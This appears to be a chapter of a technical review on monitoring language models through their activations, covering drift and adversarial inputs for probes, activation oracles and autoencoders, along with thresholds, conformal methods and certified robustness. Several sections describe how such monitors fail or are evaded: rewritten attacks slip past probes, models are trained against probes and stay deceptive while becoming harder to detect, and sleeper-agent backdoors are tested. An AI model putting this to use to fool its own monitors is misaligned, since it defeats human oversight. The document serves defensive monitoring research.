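The clearest measurements of drift in the input text come from probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on attack requests placed in very long prompts filled with code. To measure false alarms, they used ordinary coding requests padded in the same way, which averaged over 900,000 tokens.

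| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Sum of token maxima (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

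The linear probe failed because it averages token scores across the prompt. If 100 tokens each score 10 points above the rest, they raise the average by 1 point in a 1,000-token prompt but by only about 0.001 in a 900,000-token prompt. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much. Kramár and colleagues got most of the benefit at lower cost by changing how the probe combines its token scores, for example by using the highest-scoring window of ten tokens.

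An activation oracle usually reads a few chosen positions, so long prompts won't dilute its input in the same way. But the choice of positions matters. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained only on questions about system prompts named the secret word 4.4% of the time when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given only the activation at the start of the assistant's reply.

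The target's own reasoning also differs from the web text and chat logs in the usual training mix. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* kept the target's thinking mode off throughout, because mixing reasoning with ordinary replies changes the activations at the layer the oracle reads. Bauer and colleagues got a gain from training questions about written reasoning, which suggests that this mismatch matters but doesn't measure it.

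Oracles work on fine-tuned targets to some extent, as every success on the secret-word task shows, but how the target was fine-tuned matters. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, an oracle trained on the original model recovered words more easily from targets trained to give hints than from targets trained to refuse.

Even a software update can cause drift. When Torrielli and colleagues switched to a newer implementation of attention on Qwen3.6-27B, the recorded activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.87 to 0.97 with those from the old implementation. The discrepancy affected only the kind of pass used to record activations, so the model still generated the same text, and comparing its outputs before and after the update would not have revealed the drift.

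### Familiar layers are not always readable

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth, then tested them on classification questions using other layers. The oracles still did well at 33% and 66%, but substantially worse at 0% and 10%. The researchers suggest that early layers may contain less of the relevant information and that their activations are unlike the training data. Both causes probably contribute. More training could help with the unfamiliar activations, but it can't recover missing information.

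Torrielli and colleagues tested every layer of four targets on the secret-word task, with 100 samples per layer.

| Target | Layers used in training | Layers where the word is readable | Accuracy at best trained layer | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9, 18, 27 | 9–32 | 47% | 50% (layer 28) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16, 32, 48 | about 37–58 | 35% | 38% (layer 51) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10, 21, 31 | about 10–20 | 28% | 33% (layer 13) |
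| Gemma-3-27B | 15, 31, 46 | 31–59 | 53% | 56% (layer 40) |

On all four targets, the highest accuracy came from a layer that the oracle had never trained on. The differences of 3 to 5 points are within sampling error, but they show that the oracle can read a layer it never trained on about as well as one it did. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle could read almost nothing from two of the three layers it trained on, so a detector that measured only resemblance to the training data might reject layer 51 and accept layer 32.

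The researchers measured 41% accuracy at layer 48 of Qwen3.6-27B and 6% at layer 32 when choosing a layer for their experiments. Accuracy at layer 48 was 35% in their test of every layer and 23% in the main experiment, which used 100 prompts per word instead of five. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but layer 48 is clearly the better choice. No depth is a safe default, since Karvonen and colleagues found that 50% depth worked better than 75% on their own secret-keeping tasks. Testing on a few labelled secrets helps an auditor choose a layer more than any measure of familiarity does.

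### Measuring distance from ordinary activations

A single-input detector gives each activation a score for how unusual it is. *Mahalanobis distance* is a standard choice because it takes into account how much activations normally vary in each direction. It works as follows:

1. Record a reference set of ordinary activations at the layer the decoder will read.
2. Compute their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the entries vary and how they vary together.
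3. For a new activation $h$, compute

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}.$$

4. Flag the activation if $D(h)$ exceeds a threshold.

Suppose activations have two entries, with a mean of zero, variances of 9 and 1, and no correlation. The points $(3,0)$ and $(0,3)$ both have length 3, but their Mahalanobis distances from the mean are $\sqrt{9/9} = 1$ and $\sqrt{9/1} = 3$. If the ordinary activations follow a normal distribution, 61% of them have a Mahalanobis distance greater than 1, and only 1.1% have one greater than 3.

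The table adds a third point, $(30,0)$, and a second detector, *reconstruction error*. This detector rebuilds each activation using only the directions in which ordinary activations vary most, then measures how much of the original is lost. Here it uses only the first direction.

| Activation | Length | Mahalanobis distance | Reconstruction error | Direction passed to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
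| $(3,0)$ | 3 | 1 | 0 | $(1,0)$ |
| $(0,3)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | $(0,1)$ |
| $(30,0)$ | 30 | 10 | 0 | $(1,0)$ |

The test must use raw activations because, as the last column shows, an oracle's rescaling step makes $(3,0)$ and $(30,0)$ identical. An unusual length is a sign that something earlier in the process has changed, such as the layer, the software or the target. The oracle may still read the activation correctly, because the direction may be ordinary. A separate test on the rescaled activation would show whether the oracle's actual input is unusual.

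Some oracles preserve the activation's length. The appendix of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes adding the activation without rescaling it, and an abnormally long activation could disrupt such an oracle directly.

Real activations have thousands of entries, which makes Mahalanobis distance harder to use. With 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct values to estimate, and it can be inverted only if the reference set has more than 4,096 activations or the estimate is adjusted. Typical distances are also much larger, around 64 for normally distributed data, so a rule such as "more than three standard deviations" would flag everything.

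#### Nearest neighbours

Mahalanobis distance treats the reference set as one cluster, but activations may form several. Suppose activations for prose cluster around $(5,0)$ and those for computer code around $(0,5)$, in equal numbers. A new activation at $(2.5, 2.5)$ lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is 0 even though nothing in the reference set is near it.

A *nearest-neighbour* detector avoids this by averaging the new activation's distances to the few closest reference activations. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) describes a version that first scales every activation to length one. After scaling, the new activation is about 0.77 from both clusters, which is far compared with the distances within a tight cluster. Scaling also removes information about length, so this detector needs a separate test for unusual lengths.

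#### Activation subspaces

Zöngür and colleagues use the fact that much of a classifier's activation has no effect on its class scores. In its last step, the classifier multiplies the activation by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score for each class. If $W$ uses only the first entry, the activations $(2,1)$ and $(2,50)$ get identical scores, so the classifier's confidence can't show that the second is unusual.

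Their method, ActSub, works in four steps:

1. Use singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly they affect the class scores.
2. Split each activation into a "decisive" part, made of the highest-ranked directions, and an "insignificant" part. The split is placed so that both parts have about the same average length on the training data.
3. Compare the insignificant part with the most similar ones in a random tenth of the training data, using cosine similarity.
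4. Compute a confidence-like score from the decisive part, after trimming or rescaling some of its entries, and combine it with the similarity from step 3.

The insignificant part was better at detecting inputs very unlike the training data, while using only the decisive part helped detect inputs closer to it. An auditor would want both, because activations from an early layer may differ greatly from the training data, while those from a lightly fine-tuned target may differ only slightly.

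The method would be easy to adapt to a linear probe, which has a weight vector in place of $W$. Activation oracles pass the inserted activation through many layers, so they have no single matrix that separates the parts of the activation that affect the output from the parts that don't.

#### Similarity, distance and magnitude

Instead of raising a separate alarm, a detector can reduce the confidence of the answer itself. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, does this for classifiers built on language models. The method trains a small network on the model's hidden states to produce compressed vectors and a score $z_i$ for each class. It then computes two more quantities:

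- *Similarity*, $q$, is found by going through the training examples from nearest to furthest. It counts how many in a row have the same predicted class as the new input and were classified correctly, stopping at the first that doesn't qualify.
- *Distance*, $d$, compares the gap between the new input and its nearest training example with the same gap for held-out examples. It is the share of held-out examples with a larger gap, computed for each true class, and the method uses the lowest share.

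The probability of class $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{(2+q)^{d z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{d z_c}}.$$

Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 0. An ordinary softmax gives the leading class 88%. If the input is well supported, with $q = 8$ and $d = 0.9$, the formula gives that class 98%. If $q = 0$ and $d = 0.1$, it gives 53%. When the nearest training example is further away than any gap in the held-out data, $d$ is 0 and both classes get 50%.

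Schmaltz's method accepts an answer only if its probability and an adjusted version of $q$ both exceed thresholds chosen on held-out data. If no thresholds reach the required accuracy, that is a sign that the model is too weak or the data too scarce. For a decoder, the method would need labelled readings for every possible answer, so it could support a forced choice among known answers but not a search for an unknown objective.

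#### Reconstruction error in an NLA

A natural language autoencoder already produces a reconstruction error, so using it as an alarm would require no extra computation. An error far above the usual range would mean that the description does not capture the activation, either because the activation is unusual or because the verbalizer described it poorly. Sampling a few more descriptions could help distinguish these cases, since the high error is less likely to recur if it came from one poor description.

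A low error is much less informative than a high one, as Zhang and Turner's NLA with the false warm start showed. An important difference can also be too small to distinguish from the usual error. If an NLA normally leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, a hidden concept that adds 2 percentage points would rarely stand out.

#### What researchers have tested the detectors on

Zöngür and colleagues tested activation subspaces on image classifiers and reported that they outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also used image classifiers to compare Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores. Schmaltz studied classifiers that read language models' hidden states, and reported that similarity-distance-magnitude estimates are more robust to drift than ordinary recalibration. The Gemini experiments tested probes on drifted activations, but measured the probes'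 errors instead of using a separate drift detector.

None of these experiments used an activation oracle or an NLA. The layer tests on oracles measure how accuracy changes with drift, which is needed to judge a detector, but they don't check whether a detector would have predicted the change. A simple first experiment would compute each detector's score at every layer of the four targets in the table above and compare it with the oracle's accuracy there. The results for Qwen3.6-27B suggest that the scores could track accuracy poorly.

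### Setting the threshold

An auditor can set a threshold without any examples of drift. Suppose the auditor scores 199 ordinary activations, each from a different document and none used to build the detector, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the score in position $200 \times 0.95 = 190$. By the ranking argument behind split conformal prediction, a new ordinary activation scores above this threshold at most 5% of the time if the activations are exchangeable.

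A reading that uses ten activations has ten chances to trigger an alarm. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate and the tests were independent, about 40% of ordinary readings would trigger at least one alarm. Neighbouring activations are correlated, so the real rate would be lower, but nobody can calculate it in advance. The simplest fix is to score the whole reading by the highest of its ten scores, both when setting the threshold and when applying it.

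Most alarms can be false even when the threshold works as intended. Suppose 10 of 1,000 readings come from drifted inputs and the detector catches 8 of them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 50 of the 990 ordinary readings, so only 8 of about 58 alarms are real. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes each alarm more likely to be real, but the detector then misses more drift.

Kramár and colleagues instead chose their probes' thresholds to minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question 2. This method requires labelled examples of what the probe should catch, which are easier to collect for attacks than for unknown kinds of drift. They also tried using two thresholds, with a language model deciding the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model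 gave a lower error than using the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. An auditor could similarly check readings with borderline drift scores using another method before deciding whether to abstain.

A threshold is valid only for inputs like the ones used to set it. The probe in the last row of the Gemini table had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% on short prompts and 82.1% on long ones, because it uses the highest token score, and a longer prompt has more tokens that could exceed the threshold by chance. If one token in a million does so, a 10,000-token prompt triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time. Drift detectors that take the highest score over a transcript need a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

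### Detecting drift in a stream of readings

Drift too slight to detect in one reading may be obvious across a hundred. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and drift raises every score by 0.5. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, only about 13% of drifted readings trigger an alarm. But the average score of 100 independent drifted readings has a standard error of 0.1, so it will typically be five standard errors above its usual value.

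A *two-sample test* checks whether two batches of readings could plausibly come from the same source. One simple version computes the difference between the average scores of 100 old readings and 100 new ones. It then shuffles the 200 readings into two random groups 999 times and computes the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports drift. All readings from one document must stay together during shuffling, because they are not independent.

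Comparing average scores can miss a change in the activations. A more sensitive test is to train a classifier to tell old activations from new ones and measure its AUROC on held-out activations. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. Neither test shows whether the drift affects the decoder, since a large enough batch can reveal a difference that has no effect on the decoder's answers. Both tests can also miss a single strange activation among a thousand ordinary ones, so an auditor needs single-input tests as well.

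#### Weighted conformal sets

When the mix of inputs has changed but the decoder works as before on each kind of input, an auditor may be able to reuse old calibration data with *weighted conformal prediction*. This method weights each calibration reading by how common its kind of input is now, divided by how common that kind was during calibration.

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration readings came from web text and 20 from the target's reasoning, but new readings are 20% web text and 80% reasoning. Each web reading then gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and each reasoning reading gets $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The cut for the conformal set is the score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, including the new reading's weight. Because the 20 reasoning readings have 80% of the calibration weight, the calibration set is only about as informative as 31 equally weighted readings.

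If just 2 of the 100 calibration readings had come from reasoning, each would have a weight of 40, and a new reasoning reading would have 29% of the total weight. The method treats the new reading's score as if it could be arbitrarily high, so the other readings could never reach 90% and the set would have to include every candidate. This is sensible, because two examples are too few to justify a short list.

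The method assumes that the same activation has the same correct answer as before. This may hold for a new mix of topics but may fail for a different layer or a retrained sender. The method also requires knowing the weights, which are hard to estimate for high-dimensional activations unless the inputs fall into a few known groups.

#### Adaptive conformal sets

*Adaptive conformal prediction* doesn't need to know how the inputs have changed, but it does need the correct answer after each reading. It adjusts the allowed error rate as it goes:

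$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used for reading $t$, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustments. The error $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if it included it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.001, so nine successes offset one miss.

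Adding up the adjustments over $T$ readings shows why the long-run error rate approaches the target:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The value of $\alpha_t$ can't go far below 0 or above 1, because the method lists every candidate when $\alpha_t$ is below 0 and none when it is above 1. The last term therefore shrinks as $T$ grows. After 10,000 readings, the share of misses is within about 1 percentage point of 10%, whatever the drift. This share is an average over the whole stream, so misses can still be more frequent for a while after a sudden change.

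Auditors rarely learn the correct answer after each reading. In tests on agents, they could learn it by regularly inserting messages with known facts, such as the random names and signal words that Cheng and colleagues used. The results would apply to ordinary messages only if those were about as hard to read as the inserted ones.

### Abstain, recalibrate or retrain

A single flagged reading in an otherwise normal stream is a reason to abstain from that reading. When the whole stream drifts, the decoder needs to be retested on labelled examples of the new inputs, and the right response depends on the result.

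| Result on the new inputs | Response |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and calibration are unchanged | Keep the decoder and update the detector's reference set |
| High-confidence answers are still more often right, but the confidence values are off | Recalibrate |
| The decoder does badly, but a probe can find the information | Retrain the decoder, or use another one |
| Neither the decoder nor a probe can find it | Abstain, or read another layer |

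Recalibrating on the wrong examples can worsen calibration. Torrielli and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the Qwen3-8B oracle's agreement scores. Fitting it on a random half of the readings reduced the ECE on the other half from 0.067 to 0.024, but fitting it on ten words increased the ECE on the other ten from 0.061 to 0.094. An auditor should therefore recalibrate only with labeled examples that represent the new inputs.

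Retraining the oracle on a fine-tuned target can make the oracle worse at reading what the auditor is looking for, even though it removes the mismatch between the oracle's training data and the activations it will read.

### Blind spots on familiar inputs

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, tested retraining on Qwen3-8B with five secret words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book"). The oracles had the same training questions and texts, and differed only in whether their training activations came from the original model or from one fine-tuned to hide a particular word. The table shows how often each kind of oracle recovered the word from targets trained only to give hints about it. Related answers are those that a language model judged to be close in meaning.

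| Oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or related answer |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training on fine-tuned models made the oracles worse in general, but the drop was much larger for the word hidden in the training model. In targets that hid both "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, while oracles trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Both read the same kind of target, so the difference must come from the oracles.

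A probe could still find the missing word inside the oracle, but the word became less and less likely as an output towards the later layers. Removing the oracle's extra trained weights from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability the most, while removing them from the early or final layers didn't reliably help.

The blind spot probably arose because traces of the word were present throughout training but almost never helped answer the training questions, so an oracle could learn to ignore them without doing worse. The experiments show where the suppression happens but not why training produced it, and they cover only one base model and five words. The differences were also smaller for targets trained to refuse questions about their secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read.

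In this case, a distance test would probably be more likely to flag the good reading than the bad one. The oracle trained on the original model reads the word well from the "leaf" model's activations, while the oracle trained on the "leaf" model itself reads it badly. Yet the activations are further from the first oracle's training data than from the second's. This is a prediction from how such tests work, since the study reports accuracy and not distances. Confidence wouldn't reliably help either, because these oracles are often confidently wrong.

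A detector that also checks whether the decoder was right on similar inputs could do better. Schmaltz's method assigns an input a similarity of 0, and rejects it, if the decoder misread the nearest labelled example, however close that example is. This would catch the "leaf" failure if the labelled set included readings of "leaf" that the oracle got wrong. It couldn't protect against a blind spot for a secret that nobody has labelled. For that case, an auditor who retrains an oracle should keep the one trained on the original model, run both, and investigate any disagreement.

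## Adversarial inputs: what detection can and cannot guarantee

Adversarial inputs are harder to catch than ordinary drift because a person or a training process has selected them for their effect on the decoder. Drift also changes activations, but those changes are not selected for how a detector will score them.

### Three sources of pressure

Users can choose the text that the target model processes but normally can't write its activations, so they can influence a decoder only through the target. An agent that sends latent messages produces the vectors directly, so it isn't limited to vectors that some text would produce.

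The third source is the target's own training. If developers reward a model for good scores from a reader, training favours any internal change that raises the score, including changes that make the reader wrong without improving the model's behaviour. This can happen without anyone intending it. An auditor can compare a suspicious conversation with ordinary ones, but training can change the activations on every input. The auditor then has no unaffected activations to use as a reference set, unless the developers kept an earlier version of the model.

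### Why drift detectors miss chosen inputs

A detector's miss rate under drift is an average over the inputs that happen to occur. An adversary needs only one misleading input that scores below the threshold, and can search for it. A detector that catches 99% of naturally unusual inputs could therefore miss every input an adversary chooses.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that, in image classification, detectors that worked on natural images failed after tiny changes that left the meaning intact. The detectors could flag in-distribution images and miss out-of-distribution ones. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reported that the problem was still far from solved.

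Activation readers can be evaded too. The ten-token-window probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini missed 8.6% of ordinary short attacks, but 42.5% of attacks that another model had rewritten to get past safeguards. A Gemini 2.5 Flash classifier missed 8.6% of the ordinary attacks and 20.7% of the rewritten ones. Another probe missed 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. The rewriting model made a single attempt at each attack, without feedback from the probe, so none of these figures is a worst case.

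An NLA's reconstruction error would be an even weaker alarm, because it barely changes with any single claim. In Denamganaï's test, one false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting another activation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting a manipulated input is closely linked to classifying it correctly.

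A decoder that either picks an answer from a fixed list or abstains is *robust with detection* at distance $\epsilon$ on an ordinary activation $x$ if it decodes $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the same answer or abstains. Abstaining on $x$ itself counts as an error, so a decoder that always abstains does not qualify.

From this decoder we can build a classifier that never needs to abstain. Given a possibly altered input $\hat x$, it works as follows:

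1. Run the decoder on $\hat x$. If it answers, return that answer.
2. If it abstains, search for an input $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ on which it does answer, and return that answer.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

This classifier is correct whenever $\hat x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. An answer in step 1 is correct because $\hat x$ is also within $\epsilon$ of $x$. In step 2, the triangle inequality gives

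$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so the answer on $x'$ is correct too. Step 3 never happens, because the search would at least find $x$ itself.

For example, suppose an ordinary "leaf" activation is at 0 on a line and an ordinary "tree" activation is at 10. The decoder answers within a distance of 1 from each and abstains elsewhere, so it is robust with detection at distance 8. If an adversary moves the "leaf" activation to 4, the decoder abstains. The classifier searches within a distance of 4, from 0 to 8. The decoder answers only between 0 and 1 in that range, so the classifier returns "leaf". By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

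Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$. The detector abstains whenever the classifier would give a different answer for some input within $\epsilon/2$. Detection therefore increases the robust distance by at most a factor of two.

The search in step 2 is too slow on a neural network for this classifier to be practical, but the classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, so a claim that implies a far better classifier is suspicious even if that classifier is slow. He acknowledges that this part of the argument is unproven.

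He then checked fourteen published detectors for images. The share of inputs on which a detector fails is at most the sum of its false-alarm rate, its miss rate and its error rate on ordinary images. For one detector, the reported rates were 20%, 19% and 5% for changes of up to distance 4, which implies that it is robust on at least 56% of images. That in turn implies a classifier that is right on 56% of images at distance 2, when the best one known at the time was right on 10%. Twelve of the fourteen detectors implied classifiers far better than the state of the art. Most had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke many of them.

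Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier in the comparison was robust on 39% of images at a given perturbation size, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at twice that size.

The theorem applies directly to an activation oracle that makes a forced choice with an option to abstain. It doesn't apply to inputs far from every ordinary activation, which may be easy to detect. It also can't be used to check results reported only as an AUROC, because the sum requires a false-alarm rate and a miss rate at the same threshold.

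### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks researchers thought to try. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed version that returns the answer $f$ gives most often when random noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, \mathbb{P}\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

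If the top answer has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other answer has at most $p_B$, no change shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, the other answers have at most 0.1 between them, so $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$.

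The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the input. The classifier answers "leaf" on 90% of the cloud, and we don't know where the other 10% lies. In the worst case, it all lies beyond a flat boundary on the side towards which the adversary moves the input. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.64. "Leaf" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. If we know only the two probabilities about the classifier, we can't prove a larger radius.

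Smoothing has no benefit for a linear probe, because the distance from an activation to the probe's boundary is easy to compute directly. A probe with weights $(3,4)$ and offset $-5$ gives the activation $(3,4)$ a score of 20. Dividing by the length of the weights, 5, gives a distance of 4, so no change to the activation shorter than 4 can reverse the probe's decision.

#### Abstaining when the vote is close

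Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. To predict, they run $f$ on $n$ noisy copies of the input and abstain if a statistical test cannot rule out that the two most common answers are equally likely. With 100 copies and an allowed error of 0.1%, the method answers on a 70 to 30 vote and abstains on a 60 to 40 vote.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the method abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000. An adversary can force many more abstentions by moving inputs to where the vote is nearly tied. That may be enough for someone who only wants to keep a secret from an auditor, so auditors should investigate a cluster of abstentions instead of discarding it.

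Certifying a radius requires a lower bound on $p_A$, which takes far more copies. Even if all 100 copies agree, the bound is only about 0.93 at 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 0.75 when $\sigma = 0.5$. A radius of 2 would take on the order of 100,000 copies. Certifying one photograph with that many took 110 seconds, and an oracle with billions of parameters would take much longer.

Smoothing guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is true, and agreement among repeated samples has the same limitation. The guarantee also requires a fixed set of answers. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to generated text by first classifying the outputs, but the resulting guarantee requires a limit on the classifier's error rate. Forced choice would avoid the classification step.

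Researchers have also proved guarantees for some detectors. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) trained an image classifier with guarantees on out-of-distribution images and almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) obtained guarantees for existing classifiers without retraining them. Both guarantees hold only within a fixed distance of each image.

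### Why a radius around an activation does not protect the text

Suppose an auditor certifies that a reading holds for every change to the activation smaller than 0.64. A user can change the activation only indirectly, by replacing words in the target model's input. Replacing one word may move the activation by 0.1 or by 30, and nobody has a useful limit on this for a large model. The auditor therefore can't tell from the certificate how many words a user can change before the reading fails.

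*CluCERT* (2025) certifies text classifiers against changed words by smoothing over random replacements of some words with others of similar meaning. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) computed both kinds of radius, a distance between vectors and a number of flipped concepts, for image classifiers that work through human-readable concepts. More frequent random flips could lower accuracy while raising the certified number of flipped concepts, so a larger radius doesn't mean a better classifier.

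Certified radii for activations are also likely to be small relative to the activations' length. Noise with 4,096 entries has a length of about $64\sigma$. To certify changes of up to a tenth of an activation's length with $p_A = 0.9$, the noise would have to be about five times as long as the activation, and the oracle would still have to read the activation correctly. It would probably need training on noisy activations, as the image classifiers needed training on noisy images. The software update described in the previous section, which was not an attack, moved activations by at least 24% of their length.

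Smoothing can certify that changes to a vector within a given radius won't alter the decoder's reading. This helps when someone makes small changes to an otherwise trustworthy vector. It doesn't help when an agent, which controls its vectors directly, composes a misleading message from the start, or when training has already changed a target's activations, because the certificate covers only small changes made after that point.

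### When most alarms are false

Adversarial inputs are probably much rarer than drifted ones, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of those and falsely flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 999 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

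Perfect detection would raise the share of flagged inputs that are attacks to only 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 49%. For the selected Gemini probe, which had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on short coding prompts, the same calculation gives 12% for ordinary attacks and 8% for rewritten ones.

A second reader can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it has the same error rates and checks only the flagged inputs, about 90 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, which raises the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 90%. If it makes the same mistakes as the first reader, that share stays at 9%.

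### Readers with different training

Two copies of a decoder trained on the same data will probably share most of their errors. In the blind-spot experiment from *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, changing only the source of the training activations made a large difference, but the oracles were otherwise the same and might share other blind spots. A decoder from another model family would be more independent, but it may be unable to read the target at all, as when the Ministral decoder scored zero on Llama activations. A probe or an NLA built on the target model is a more practical second reader.

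### Readers kept out of training

A detector can also lose its independence during the target's training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned language models to satisfy probes for harmfulness. When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them almost perfectly, but harmfulness scores remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who audited the models with the same probes would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

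Updating the probes throughout training produced much better behaviour. In a separate experiment on lying under pressure, the honesty score of Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New linear probes fitted after training still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the values for the original models.

The researchers present this as evidence against a rule that developers should never train on interpretability signals. The result is encouraging, though those AUROCs come from labelled examples like the ones used to fit the probes. They show that the model still represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, but they don't show that a probe would catch the model's own concealed behaviour.

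*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy, and concluded that held-out probes add little when retraining is possible. Its measurements were noisy. Preference-based training preserved detectability better than supervised fine-tuning did. However, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) report in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that training against a deception detector in a realistic coding environment could leave a model deceptive but harder to detect.

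These results support keeping at least one reader that never contributes to the training signal. Using that reader to choose between models also weakens it. Suppose a training method always produces a deceptive model, and the held-out reader misses one in five of them. If the developer retrains after every alarm and the attempts are independent, there is an 89% chance that a deceptive model will get past the reader within ten attempts. The developer should therefore count every failed audit, including those of discarded versions.

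### Planted cases and adaptive attackers

Auditors can test a whole procedure on a model with a known hidden behaviour, much as planted signals test a single reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when its prompt gives the year as 2023 and dangerously when it gives 2024. They built a probe from the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts, such as a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe detected the hidden behaviour without any examples of the trigger or the behaviour. However, many other directions in the activations also separated normal from dangerous behaviour, so planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by itself.

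Such a test is fair only if the auditor chooses the method beforehand. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used the base model to choose a layer for each of its ten probes, then kept those layers for the planted model. Choosing the layers that worked best on the planted model would have overstated how well the probes would work on an unknown model.

Auditors also need to repeat the tests whenever the decoder changes. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint had misled the model, and detect an undisclosed fabrication. All scores improved early in NLA training, but some fell with further training.

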